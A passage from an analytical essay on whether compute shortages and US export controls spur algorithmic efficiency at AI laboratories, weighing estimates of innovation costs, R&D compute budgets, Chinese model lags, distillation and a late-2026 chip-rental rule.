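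The reply makes the thesis unfalsifiable if the only evidence of scarcity is the efficiency work itself. Every laboratory would like more compute than it has. If DeepSeek's efficiency gains show that scarcity drives innovation, and Anthropic's show that Anthropic must have been short of compute too, then no laboratory's discovery could count against the thesis.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that additional work by AI systems had already roughly doubled the speed of research without running into a shortage of compute. If compute had strictly limited research, the extra labour would have made little difference. Davidson adds that compute could still become a bottleneck later. This independent evidence suggests that rich laboratories were short enough of compute to care about saving it, but that other inputs could still speed up their research.

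Even if the reply succeeds, it weakens the case about DeepSeek. If ordinary shortages make the richest companies look for savings, DeepSeek would have had a similar reason to look without export controls. The defender would then need to show that the additional shortage caused by the controls led to additional innovation. The defender also cannot consistently claim that American laboratories neglected efficiency because they had plenty of chips and that they pursued it because they were short of them.

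### Better versions of one approach, or a different approach

Most of the evidence against entrenchment concerns efficiency within an existing approach. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured such gains by training small models with the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and changes to the models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient overall, or nearly twice as efficient each year. All of this came from improving the same basic kind of language model. Small runs may miss methods that help mostly at large scale.

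There is much less evidence about different approaches. Reasoning models show that a rich laboratory can change how it trains a model and what the model does before answering, but they are still transformers. Untested approaches have no loss curves to compare, and companies seldom publish their failures. The transformer may have succeeded for so long because it is the best design available, or because, like Arthur's technology A, it was locked in by early adoption. The evidence fits both explanations equally well.

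Researchers outside the richest laboratories have proposed alternatives to existing methods. In 2023 Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon and Tri Dao of Princeton published Mamba, a design whose memory use does not grow with the length of the text. University researchers have fewer chips than any leading developer, but they also have more freedom to work on ideas without an obvious product, so it is unclear from this example whether the shortage of chips or the freedom mattered.

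Companies under the chip restrictions offer a better test of whether a shortage frees a laboratory from existing methods, and so far they provide little evidence that it does. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, replaced most of the attention in a model it released in January 2025 with a more efficient method. It returned to ordinary attention in its M2 model that October, after finding that the replacement did worse on complex reasoning. DeepSeek made attention much more efficient in V3 and V4 but kept the transformer.

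## How much compute the search for better algorithms needs

A laboratory with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, so a shortage may slow the research it is supposed to encourage. How much it slows research depends partly on how much compute a discovery takes.

### The cost of 36 innovations

Barnett estimated how much compute it took to develop 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or both. For each one, Barnett added up the estimated operations needed to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including models trained only for comparison. Barnett also recorded the total speed of the hardware, because some methods need many chips at once but only briefly.

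| Innovation | Year | Operations in the original paper |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | 1.9 × 10^21 |
| ZeroBubble pipeline schedule | 2023 | Negligible |
| DeepSeek's smaller experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Meta's multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
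| Balancing experts with a bias | 2024 | 2.8 × 10^21 |

The 36 innovations together took about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, less than half of what V3's final training run used. At V3's training speed, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could have run the published experiments on latent attention in about two and a half days, for roughly $250,000. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run, but even at a fifth of that speed, these would have taken less than two weeks.

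Nine of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Eight of them do the same mathematics faster, so engineers know the results will be the same and need only run a few training steps to measure the speed. These runs may still need a lot of hardware. The ZeroBubble experiments used the equivalent of about 16 A100s, and a 2021 method for splitting a model across a large cluster used about 1,500.

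Among the other 27, the number of operations per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 3.4. Hardware speed grew 2.1-fold a year across the innovations for which Barnett could estimate it. Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so the compute bill for a typical innovation nearly doubled annually. If researchers needed all these operations, a laboratory with a fixed amount of compute that could run 100 typical projects one year could run only 40 the next year, 16 the year after and six the year after that. But researchers who had more hardware also used more operations, so part of the growth may reflect the hardware available to them.

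Barnett then estimated how many innovations a limit on compute would have ruled out. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half, and so would a cap of eight H100 chips. Barnett concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls were unlikely to slow it in rival countries. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s had nearly 400 times the computing speed of the eight H100s in that cap.

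Most of the innovations that fit under the GPT-2 cap are older. In Barnett's table, 17 of the 22 innovations published before 2023 used less than 2 × 10^21 operations, roughly GPT-2's training compute. Only four of the 14 published since then did, and none of DeepSeek's five was among those four. If the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation with non-negligible compute would use about 10^24 operations, and the median hardware would be about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thought that caps at those levels might slow progress by then, although they would still be 10 to 100 times below what frontier developers used for training in 2025.

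Finding these methods took more compute than the table suggests, because papers seldom report failed experiments and the first paper on a method may not show that it works in a very large model. But with less compute, the researchers could have run smaller experiments and abandoned unpromising ones sooner, so they may not have needed all the compute they used. Barnett also had no data on methods that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic kept private, and did not cover reinforcement learning or other work after pretraining.

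Barnett also suggested that strong caps might shift research towards innovations that take less compute to develop and are most useful in models that use less of it. This version of the scarcity thesis is plausible, but the data can't be used to test it because they come from years when the leading laboratories had relatively abundant compute.

### How laboratories divide their compute

Company accounts give some idea of what the published papers omit. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

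| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

The remainder paid for experiments of various sizes, for generating training data, and for models that the companies never released. The figures are rough because Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over time, and took OpenAI's total from press reports of documents shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the operations performed is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

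Even so, both Chinese companies spent most of their research compute on something other than final runs. If a company short of chips could easily do without experiments, it could have cut them and trained a larger model. A company that is catching up should also need fewer experiments, because it can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu considered three companies too few to settle the matter. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, and would be about 12% without its video models.

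Failures could explain much of the difference between these budgets and Barnett's low totals. If one test of an idea costs c and a share q of ideas succeed, each success costs on average

c / q

If a test takes 10^23 operations and one idea in 20 works, each success takes an average of 2 × 10^24 operations, well over half of V3's final run. A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute could make as many discoveries if, for example, one in five of its ideas worked and each test used 40% as much compute. A shortage gives researchers a reason to choose ideas more carefully and use less compute to test them, but a tenfold improvement is hard to achieve. Using less compute usually means testing on smaller models, which can give the wrong result.

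### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Some methods save the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one, while others save a larger proportion as the training run grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) expresses the saving as a function f(C), where C is the compute the old method needs. The new method reaches the same performance with C / f(C) compute.

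They compared modern transformers with the LSTM, one of the word-by-word networks that transformers replaced. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient in small models with a fairly high prediction error, and 29 times as efficient at the lowest error they compared. Extending the trend to the compute of leading models in 2023 gave a factor of 352 for an early form of transformer. Most later refinements, such as better ways of encoding a token's position, improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their combined benefit changed little with scale.

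Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but could account for a factor of only about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this came from two changes, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and amount of training text. For training runs of only 10^16 operations, they thought the gain from algorithms over about a decade might be just 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they expected from hardware. A laboratory whose compute stayed the same would therefore miss much of the measured progress, even if it knew about every new algorithm.

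A small example, with invented numbers, shows how a laboratory can overlook such a method. Let the saving be

f(C) = (C / 10^20)^0.2

Two laboratories each test new ideas at a thousandth of the size of their final training run.

| Laboratory | Size of test | Saving in the test | Size of final run | Saving in the final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10^20 | 1.0 times | 10^23 | 4.0 times |
| Large | 10^22 | 2.5 times | 10^25 | 10 times |

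The small laboratory sees no benefit and drops a method that would have cut the compute for its own final run to a quarter. If a rival idea cut compute by a factor of 1.5 at every size, the small laboratory would choose that one instead. It could avoid the mistake by running further tests at 10^18 and 10^19 operations, which would add only 11% to the compute used for testing. From the smallest test to the largest, the savings factors would be 0.4, 0.63 and 1.0, and the upward trend would be a reason to try a larger run. But real results are noisier, and a trend may not continue.

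*Rethinking LLM Advancement* tested for this pattern by training models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. In the next table, a value below 1 means that a method needed more compute than the basic model. Layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, and sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones.

| Method | Saving in the smaller model | Saving in the larger model |
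|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

A researcher testing only the smaller model would have rejected both kinds of attention, although neither did much harm in the larger one. The two methods that helped at both sizes helped less in the larger model, so small tests can also exaggerate how much a method will help a larger model. In an essay on software progress, Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale.

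Two model sizes are weak evidence for a trend, and some of the results are inconsistent. Both kinds of attention ended with a lower prediction error than the basic larger model, so by the researchers' own definition their savings should have been at least 1. Researchers also disagree about which methods depend on scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* lists mixtures of experts among the methods that help most in very large models, while Gundlach and colleagues counted them as a constant twofold saving.

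Gundlach and colleagues' larger numbers are uncertain too. Epoch AI objected that the researchers extrapolated from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude, and that better training data might explain much of the progress instead. After talking to Hans Gundlach, Epoch AI reported that the experiments were small because the project was short of compute.

A method whose benefits grow with scale can still be easy to discover. The transformer is the clearest case of gains that grow with scale, yet *Rethinking LLM Advancement* estimates from Google's original, inexpensive experiments that the transformer was already 20 to 50 times as efficient as its rivals. The Chinchilla correction was harder to find because, according to Gundlach and colleagues, the old and new training recipes give similar results at the small scales where Kaplan and colleagues first tested, and the results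 diverge only in larger runs.

### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer chips

A laboratory that can't get chips might hire more people to design better experiments. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and research compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of the two inputs, which gives

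ln(K / H) = constant + σ × ln(w / r)

Here K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If a small rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads companies to use much more compute per person, σ is high and compute and staff are substitutes.

This version gave an estimate of 2.58, which implies that chips and researchers are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers doesn't help unless the company also runs more experiments.

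The two versions give different estimates because compute became cheaper while frontier models grew. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of an operation falls to a tenth, frontier training runs become 100 times as large, and companies use 100 times as much research compute per person. In the first version, compute's price relative to wages fell tenfold and compute per person rose a hundredfold, so σ is 2. In the second, a frontier-sized experiment costs ten times as much, yet companies still run the same number per person, so σ is 0.

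The difference is very large in practice. The next table shows how many researchers a laboratory would need to keep up its research after losing compute, if researchers and compute start out equally important.

| σ | With half the compute | With a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.6 times as many | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 2 times as many | 10 times as many |
| 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

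Neither estimate is reliable enough to choose a row. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below 1, the line between substitutes and complements. For the second, they had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they acknowledged that it could badly distort the estimate.

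The second version probably describes methods whose value shows only in large runs, while the first describes methods that researchers can judge from small ones. Whitfill and Wu allowed for this with a factor x, the number of small experiments that can replace one at full size. If a test at a thousandth of the size is just as informative, x is 1,000. They treated x as fixed, but a laboratory short of chips has a strong incentive to get better at predicting the results of large runs from small tests, and that skill would partly replace compute.

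*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include both Whitfill and Wu, calls the earlier findings inconclusive. The best test it proposes is for a laboratory to give its teams random amounts of staff and compute, which would be expensive. A cheaper one is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

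Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to estimate the effect of small changes in an input without knowing σ. If a company spends its money efficiently, an input's share of the research budget shows how much research depends on it. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute made up the rest, losing 10% of it would reduce research effort by about 7%. This method works less well where export controls limit a company's compute.

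Whitfill and Wu's data also end before AI agents did much research. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. These models do some of the work of engineers but run on chips, so a shortage of compute now also leaves a laboratory with less of this labour.

### What a shortage encourages and what it blocks

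A compute shortage can most easily encourage methods that engineers can check in a few training steps. These include communication software and pipeline schedules such as V3's DualPipe, because they change the speed of training but not its result. DeepSeek could test them on the cluster it already had, though it could not have tested software for 16,000 chips in the same way on 2,000.

Changes to a model's design take more compute to test, because researchers have to train models to find out whether quality suffers. The severity of the shortage therefore matters a great deal. DeepSeek had more than enough chips for the published experiments on latent attention, and probably for many failed ones, so a shortage could motivate it to look for better designs and still leave it enough compute to test them. A university group with eight H100s would have needed nearly two years for the same experiments,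 even at V3's training speed. The group could have run the experiments on the balancing method, which took less than a fiftieth as many operations.

A shortage of compute is most likely to block methods that look useless until a model is large. Epoch AI suggests that training models to reason would probably have been a waste of time at GPT-2's size and became important at around GPT-4's. A laboratory needed a strong model before the idea was worth testing, which helps explain why OpenAI's o1 came before DeepSeek's R1. Laboratories with little compute will seldom make this kind of discovery first, though they can often follow within months.

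## How efficient compute-poor laboratories have been, 2024 to 2026

If a shortage of compute is essential to efficiency, laboratories with little compute should improve their efficiency faster than those with plenty, for as long as the shortage lasts. If a shortage only makes efficiency gains come sooner, compute-poor laboratories may get ahead for a while, but their lead should be small and their rivals should soon catch up. Compute-poor laboratories could also fall behind in efficiency, if the experiments they can't run matter more than the pressure to use less compute.

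No laboratory publishes its efficiency year by year, so outsiders have to infer it from what its models cost to train, how much compute it has, and how many months its models trail the frontier.

### Whether V3 was ahead of the trend

Amodei argued that V3 was on trend. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, and V3 appeared roughly a year after the American models it resembled. He thought those models were still better, and that their developers could have matched V3 with about half the compute. Ordinary progress would therefore make V3 about 4 × 2 = 8 times cheaper to train than the American models.

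Dario Amodei said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. DeepSeek-V3's final training run cost $5.6 million. That is an eighth of Sonnet's cost only if Sonnet cost about $45 million. Amodei concluded that V3 was on trend at best.

A year is too long an interval, since Amodei himself compared V3 with American models 7 to 10 months older. If the cost falls by a factor g each year, the interval is t years, and the older model is better by a factor q, the expected saving is

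q × g^t

Amodei's fourfold rate is a guess, and published estimates fall on either side of it. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues judged models by how well they predict text and estimated that the compute needed for a given result fell about threefold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues combined results from many tests and estimated about sixfold. Scores on tests of ability also reflect what a model learns after pretraining, which may explain part of the difference. The table still uses Amodei's factor of two for quality.

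| Yearly fall in cost (g) | Saving expected after 7 to 10 months | Cost of the older model that would put V3 on trend |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.8–5.0 times | $21–28 million |
| 4 times | 4.5–6.3 times | $25–35 million |
| 6 times | 5.7–8.9 times | $32–50 million |

If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper. That reduction is slightly larger than a threefold trend would produce, in line with a fourfold trend, and slightly smaller than a sixfold trend would produce.

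The verdict depends even more on how good V3 was. Amodei relied partly on Anthropic's internal tests, while V3 matched Sonnet on DeepSeek's own tests. If the two models were equal, a fourfold annual trend predicts a saving of only 2.2 to 3.2 times, and V3's saving was about twice that. At that rate, a twofold improvement takes six months, so even on the reading most favourable to DeepSeek, its lead was a matter of months, as one would expect if the shortage only sped up innovation.

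### What a trend leaves unexplained

Even if V3 was exactly on trend, the chip shortage could still have caused its savings. The trend combines results from many laboratories, including DeepSeek, and shows how fast costs fall but not why. If expensive compute leads every laboratory to economise, scarcity in the ordinary sense is one of the trend's causes.

A laboratory can also start behind the trend and catch up. In July 2024 Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones. If DeepSeek was in that position and had caught up by December, it closed a fourfold gap in five months. If the leaders' efficiency was growing fourfold a year, it would have grown by a factor of 1.8 over those months, so DeepSeek's would have grown by a factor of about seven.

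Both inputs are rough, but such growth is much faster than any estimate for the frontier. It is consistent with the prediction that scarcity makes laboratories improve faster, but catching up would explain it equally well, because a follower can adopt in months what the leaders took years to work out. The better test is whether compute-poor laboratories keep gaining after they have caught up.

A trend helps estimate how long the savings would have taken without DeepSeek. Amodei predicted that American companies would soon reach the same costs through their own work. Anthropic's record of falling losses from fairly small training runs fits that prediction, though it can't show how much Anthropic learned from DeepSeek's papers.

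### Compute gaps and capability gaps

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now usually called Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI, which reported this in April 2026, concluded that better methods probably couldn't make up for a tenfold gap. A more efficient method narrows the gap only if it helps compute-poor laboratories more than compute-rich ones. Epoch AI saw no reason to expect compute-poor laboratories to find new methods much faster, and thought the opposite more likely.

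Chinese models have stayed fairly close to the frontier. DeepSeek estimated that its V4-Pro model trailed the best American models in reasoning by about 3 to 6 months, and placed it just below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning tests. V4-Pro also trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests of broad knowledge. In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, Anthropic argues for keeping the American lead in compute but concedes that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in model intelligence.

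Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic of the newsletter Exponential View gave a much more favourable estimate of Chinese efficiency in May 2026, after a week visiting 14 Chinese AI and robotics laboratories. Huxiu published a translation of their account, *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), whose title compares Chinese AI to Toyota's victory over Detroit. By their figures, the United States had nearly eight times China's AI computing capacity at the start of 2026, and China's capacity at the end of 2025 was about what America's had been two years earlier.

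If capability depended only on compute, Chinese models should have trailed by at least two years. Azhar and Petrovic cited two much shorter estimates of the lag, one from DeepSeek and one of eight months from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They concluded that Chinese laboratories were getting four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as scaling laws would predict.

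This estimate assumes that training efficiency stays roughly constant, so it credits Chinese laboratories with progress that everybody made. Suppose the United States has R times as much compute as China, American compute grows by a factor c each year, and a Chinese model matches an American one that is t years older. American developers had less compute when they trained that older model, by a factor of c^t. The Chinese laboratory's advantage over the American methods of that time is therefore

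R / c^t

American methods have since improved by a factor of g^t, so the advantage over current American methods is only

R / (c × g)^t

If an eightfold gap equals two years of growth, c is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The table uses these figures.

| Lag of Chinese models | Advantage over older American methods | Over current methods if g = 3 | Over current methods if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
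| 3 months | 6.2 times | 4.7 times | 3.9 times |
| 6 months | 4.8 times | 2.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 8 months | 4.0 times | 1.9 times | 1.2 times |
| 9 months | 3.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.0 times |

The second column nearly reproduces Azhar and Petrovic's range. The other two show how much of the efficiency advantage may be ordinary progress. Chinese laboratories would be between 1.2 and 1.9 times as efficient as American ones if the lag were eight months, and no more efficient if the lag were nine months and the trend sixfold.

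The size of the compute gap is uncertain too. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used a fivefold gap, which would cut every figure in the table by more than a third. The group also pointed out that both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses, so the national ratio may be a poor measure of the gap between any two laboratories. Azhar and Petrovic observed that five laboratories dominate training in the United States, while China spreads its compute over many more. If a leading Chinese laboratory has less than an eighth of its American rival's compute, it is more efficient than the table suggests.

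Estimates of the lag differ because they measure different things. DeepSeek's figure is for reasoning tests, where its models do best. Public tests also leave out unreleased models. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI warned in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that the gap may be widening, because American companies have many such models. Chinese developers have released many of their most capable systems, so comparing only public models would make China look closer to the frontier than it is.

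By late November 2026 the outlook for Chinese laboratories had worsened. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months and blamed export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. The forecast lag is only a month longer than the one the US government had already estimated, so the two figures alone are weak evidence of a decline.

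### Whether Chinese laboratories improved faster

The two views differ about how fast efficiency grows, so high efficiency at one moment can't decide between them. According to Azhar and Petrovic, the American lead over China in computing capacity widened from threefold in 2023 to nearly eightfold by early 2026. If Chinese laboratories stayed equally far behind in capability, they must have made up the difference with better methods. Their efficiency relative to American laboratories would have had to rise by a factor of roughly 1.5 each year for about two and a half years.

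Epoch AI, by contrast, tentatively guessed that the gaps in overall compute and capability had not changed much, which would mean that efficiency grew at about the same rate in both countries. It did find that the gap in training compute had widened, though not dramatically. It lacked good data on companies' total compute.

The evidence for faster growth therefore depends on a count of chips that nobody can check closely. Even if Azhar and Petrovic's count is right, the shortage is only one possible reason for the difference.

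### Liang Wenfeng on need, curiosity and chips

In a July 2024 interview famous for his complaint about chip bans, Liang did not mention chips when he explained how latent attention, DeepSeek's best-known method, began. In ChinaTalk's translation, the interviewer had heard that it started from a young researcher's personal interest. Liang replied that the researcher had reviewed how attention mechanisms were evolving and decided to design an alternative, and that DeepSeek then formed a team that spent months making it work.

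Liang thought Chinese companies had enough money to innovate but lacked confidence and the ability to organise talented people. "More investments do not equal more innovation," he said. He also said that anyone on his staff could use the training cluster without asking for approval. This suggests the company had some compute to spare for experiments, even if it lacked enough for larger training runs. The management research links this kind of slack to innovation.

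The other main statement is less certain to be genuine. In May 2026 DeepSeek completed its first outside fundraising, worth 50 billion yuan, and Liang spoke to investors in a four-hour online meeting. A purported transcript later circulated in China, but DeepSeek has not confirmed it. The Low Down, Momentum Works' newsletter on Asia's digital economy, published a translation of selected answers and warned that it might contain errors.

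In the transcript, Liang makes the complacency argument in its simplest form. He says DeepSeek's costs should be lower than those of American companies, which don't develop the skill of keeping costs down "because they don't have to do it". He was well placed to know why DeepSeek had learned to save, but had no direct knowledge of how OpenAI or Anthropic worked. He was also speaking to investors, who would want to hear that DeepSeek's low costs were a lasting advantage.

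The transcript also contains evidence for the other side. The meeting covered the compute gap with the United States, but Liang attributed the gap in post-training (the work that follows pretraining) mainly to high-quality labelled data. American companies had started working on this data earlier, with more money and more chips. He said that China's laboratories needed time, and that neither money nor chips limited how fast they could expand. In an earlier answer, he had said that DeepSeek couldn't afford as much labelling as its American rivals, so his account of the bottleneck is not entirely consistent.

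He also told investors that exploratory research uses very few chips because it depends on ideas. If so, researchers can come up with new ideas whether or not chips are scarce. A shortage would matter mostly later, when a laboratory decides which ideas to develop and test at scale.

The statements show that DeepSeek's managers wanted to save compute and thought American companies felt less need to do so. Liang didn't say what DeepSeek would have built with unrestricted chips. His remark about need also applies to money, which DeepSeek had less of than its American rivals.

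### Capability from other laboratories' compute

A laboratory can look efficient because another company paid for some of the compute behind its models' capability. The most direct way this happens is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI showed how well distillation can work using DeepSeek's own results from distilling R1 into several smaller models in Alibaba's Qwen family. Those results include scores on AIME and MATH, which test competition mathematics, and GPQA, which consists of difficult science questions.

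| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored nearly as high as R1 on MATH but almost a third lower on GPQA. Someone who looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate how much of R1's capability the smaller model had kept. Distillation can similarly shorten a measured lag if the tests cover what the weaker model learned best.

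Epoch AI guessed that distillation could cut the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold. It doesn't take much data, since about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Most of the corrected figures for China's efficiency advantage are between one and four times, so distillation alone could account for all of it.

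How much Chinese developers have relied on distillation is disputed. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of it. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's leading model on a large scale, according to Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*. China's foreign ministry replied that the country's progress in AI came from self-reliance and openness. Anthropic and the White House both have an interest in making these accusations.

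Better evidence comes from what happened when distillation became harder. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but fell behind schedule. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes an anonymous person familiar with the matter, who attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. If Z.ai could have easily replaced the outputs of American models, the safeguards would not have delayed the release.

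Distillation can't explain latent attention or V4's sparse attention, which save memory whatever text a model learns from. Nor can it fully explain reasoning ability, because developers usually also need large-scale reinforcement learning. Compute-rich companies distil too, to make small versions of their own models, but poorer laboratories can learn from a stronger model that someone else paid to train. A shortage of compute gives them a reason to do so, but the method works only while some richer laboratory keeps making better models.

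Copied ideas save compute in a similar way. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and guessed, speculatively, that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. Part of that saving may have come from DeepSeek's methods, and part from knowing in advance that reinforcement learning would work. But even a laboratory that understood a rival's method perfectly would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime.

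### Chips, money and people

Some Chinese laboratories had more compute than one would expect under the export rules. Amodei argued that if DeepSeek had any H100s, somebody must have smuggled them, since the United States had banned their sale to China from the start. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the rules.

Renting chips abroad was easier and mostly legal. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asia, according to a Korean news report, *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* (황, 2026). Data centre workers told the magazine Caijing, in an article carried by Wallstreetcn, that by August 2026 many Chinese companies had settled on training abroad and serving users at home. Kratsios said that Moonshot had trained on Nvidia's advanced GB300 systems in Thailand.

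An estimate that leaves out rented or smuggled chips makes a laboratory look more efficient than it is. Azhar and Petrovic counted data centres in Malaysia and Singapore, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Access to chips abroad also weakens the incentive to save compute. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. If a company can buy as much as it likes at that price, saving an hour of compute that would otherwise cost $2 is worth $3.20 to it. A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute would have to value an hour at $20 to gain as much as the rival from a new method. A company that can't get more chips even at the higher price has a stronger incentive to save compute, but the estimate suggests that for many companies the controls mainly raised the price of compute rather than cutting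 off the supply.

Chinese AI start-ups were also short of money. They raised $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $285 billion in the United States, according to Azhar and Petrovic. The export controls may explain part of the difference, since investors have less reason to fund a company that can't buy chips. But companies with so much less money would have been short of compute even without the controls, so their efficiency can't show what the controls themselves achieved.

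Azhar and Petrovic emphasised competition and openness as well as scarcity. They met researchers who worked past one in the morning, and found that doctoral students often led important projects. Most laboratories published their methods. Moonshot was using latent attention in its models within about a year of V2, and Z.ai and the financial company Ant adopted it later. When companies share results, each can run fewer experiments, which makes all of them look more efficient.

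This openness better explains how savings spread through China than why China would lead the United States, because American researchers can read the same papers. It also makes any lead short-lived, as the accelerator view predicts. In Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, a British visitor on a similar tour thought the efficiency gains were real but asked whether Chinese AI as a whole was more imitation than innovation.

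In every Chinese laboratory that Azhar and Petrovic visited, researchers said they didn't have enough compute, so they ran fewer experiments and built smaller models. Anyone who credits the shortage with making these laboratories efficient should also count against it the discoveries they couldn't make for lack of chips.

### A new restriction to learn from

On 16 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule against renting restricted chips abroad, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing controls.

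According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will use its advanced chips to provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American buyers.

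"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number. An H800 can perform up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it counts for about 15,800 units. The limit is therefore about 760 H800s, well under half of the 2,048 that trained V3. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero similarly judged, in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026), that the limit covers almost any AI data centre.

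The rule's first effect may be to show how much Chinese laboratories depended on rented chips. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects gaps of a year or longer if it loses all its overseas compute. If releases slow that much after such a loss, Moonshot's earlier models depended more on abundant foreign chips than talk of Chinese efficiency suggests.

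The new rule may also show how laboratories respond to a sudden loss of compute. Z.ai already provides an example of both efficiency and delay. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, by the company's account, performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. Z.ai's larger model was late, and the new rule could delay it into 2027 or beyond. Z.ai must have designed GLM-5.4 before the rule existed, so the rule can't have caused the model's efficiency, though earlier shortages might have.

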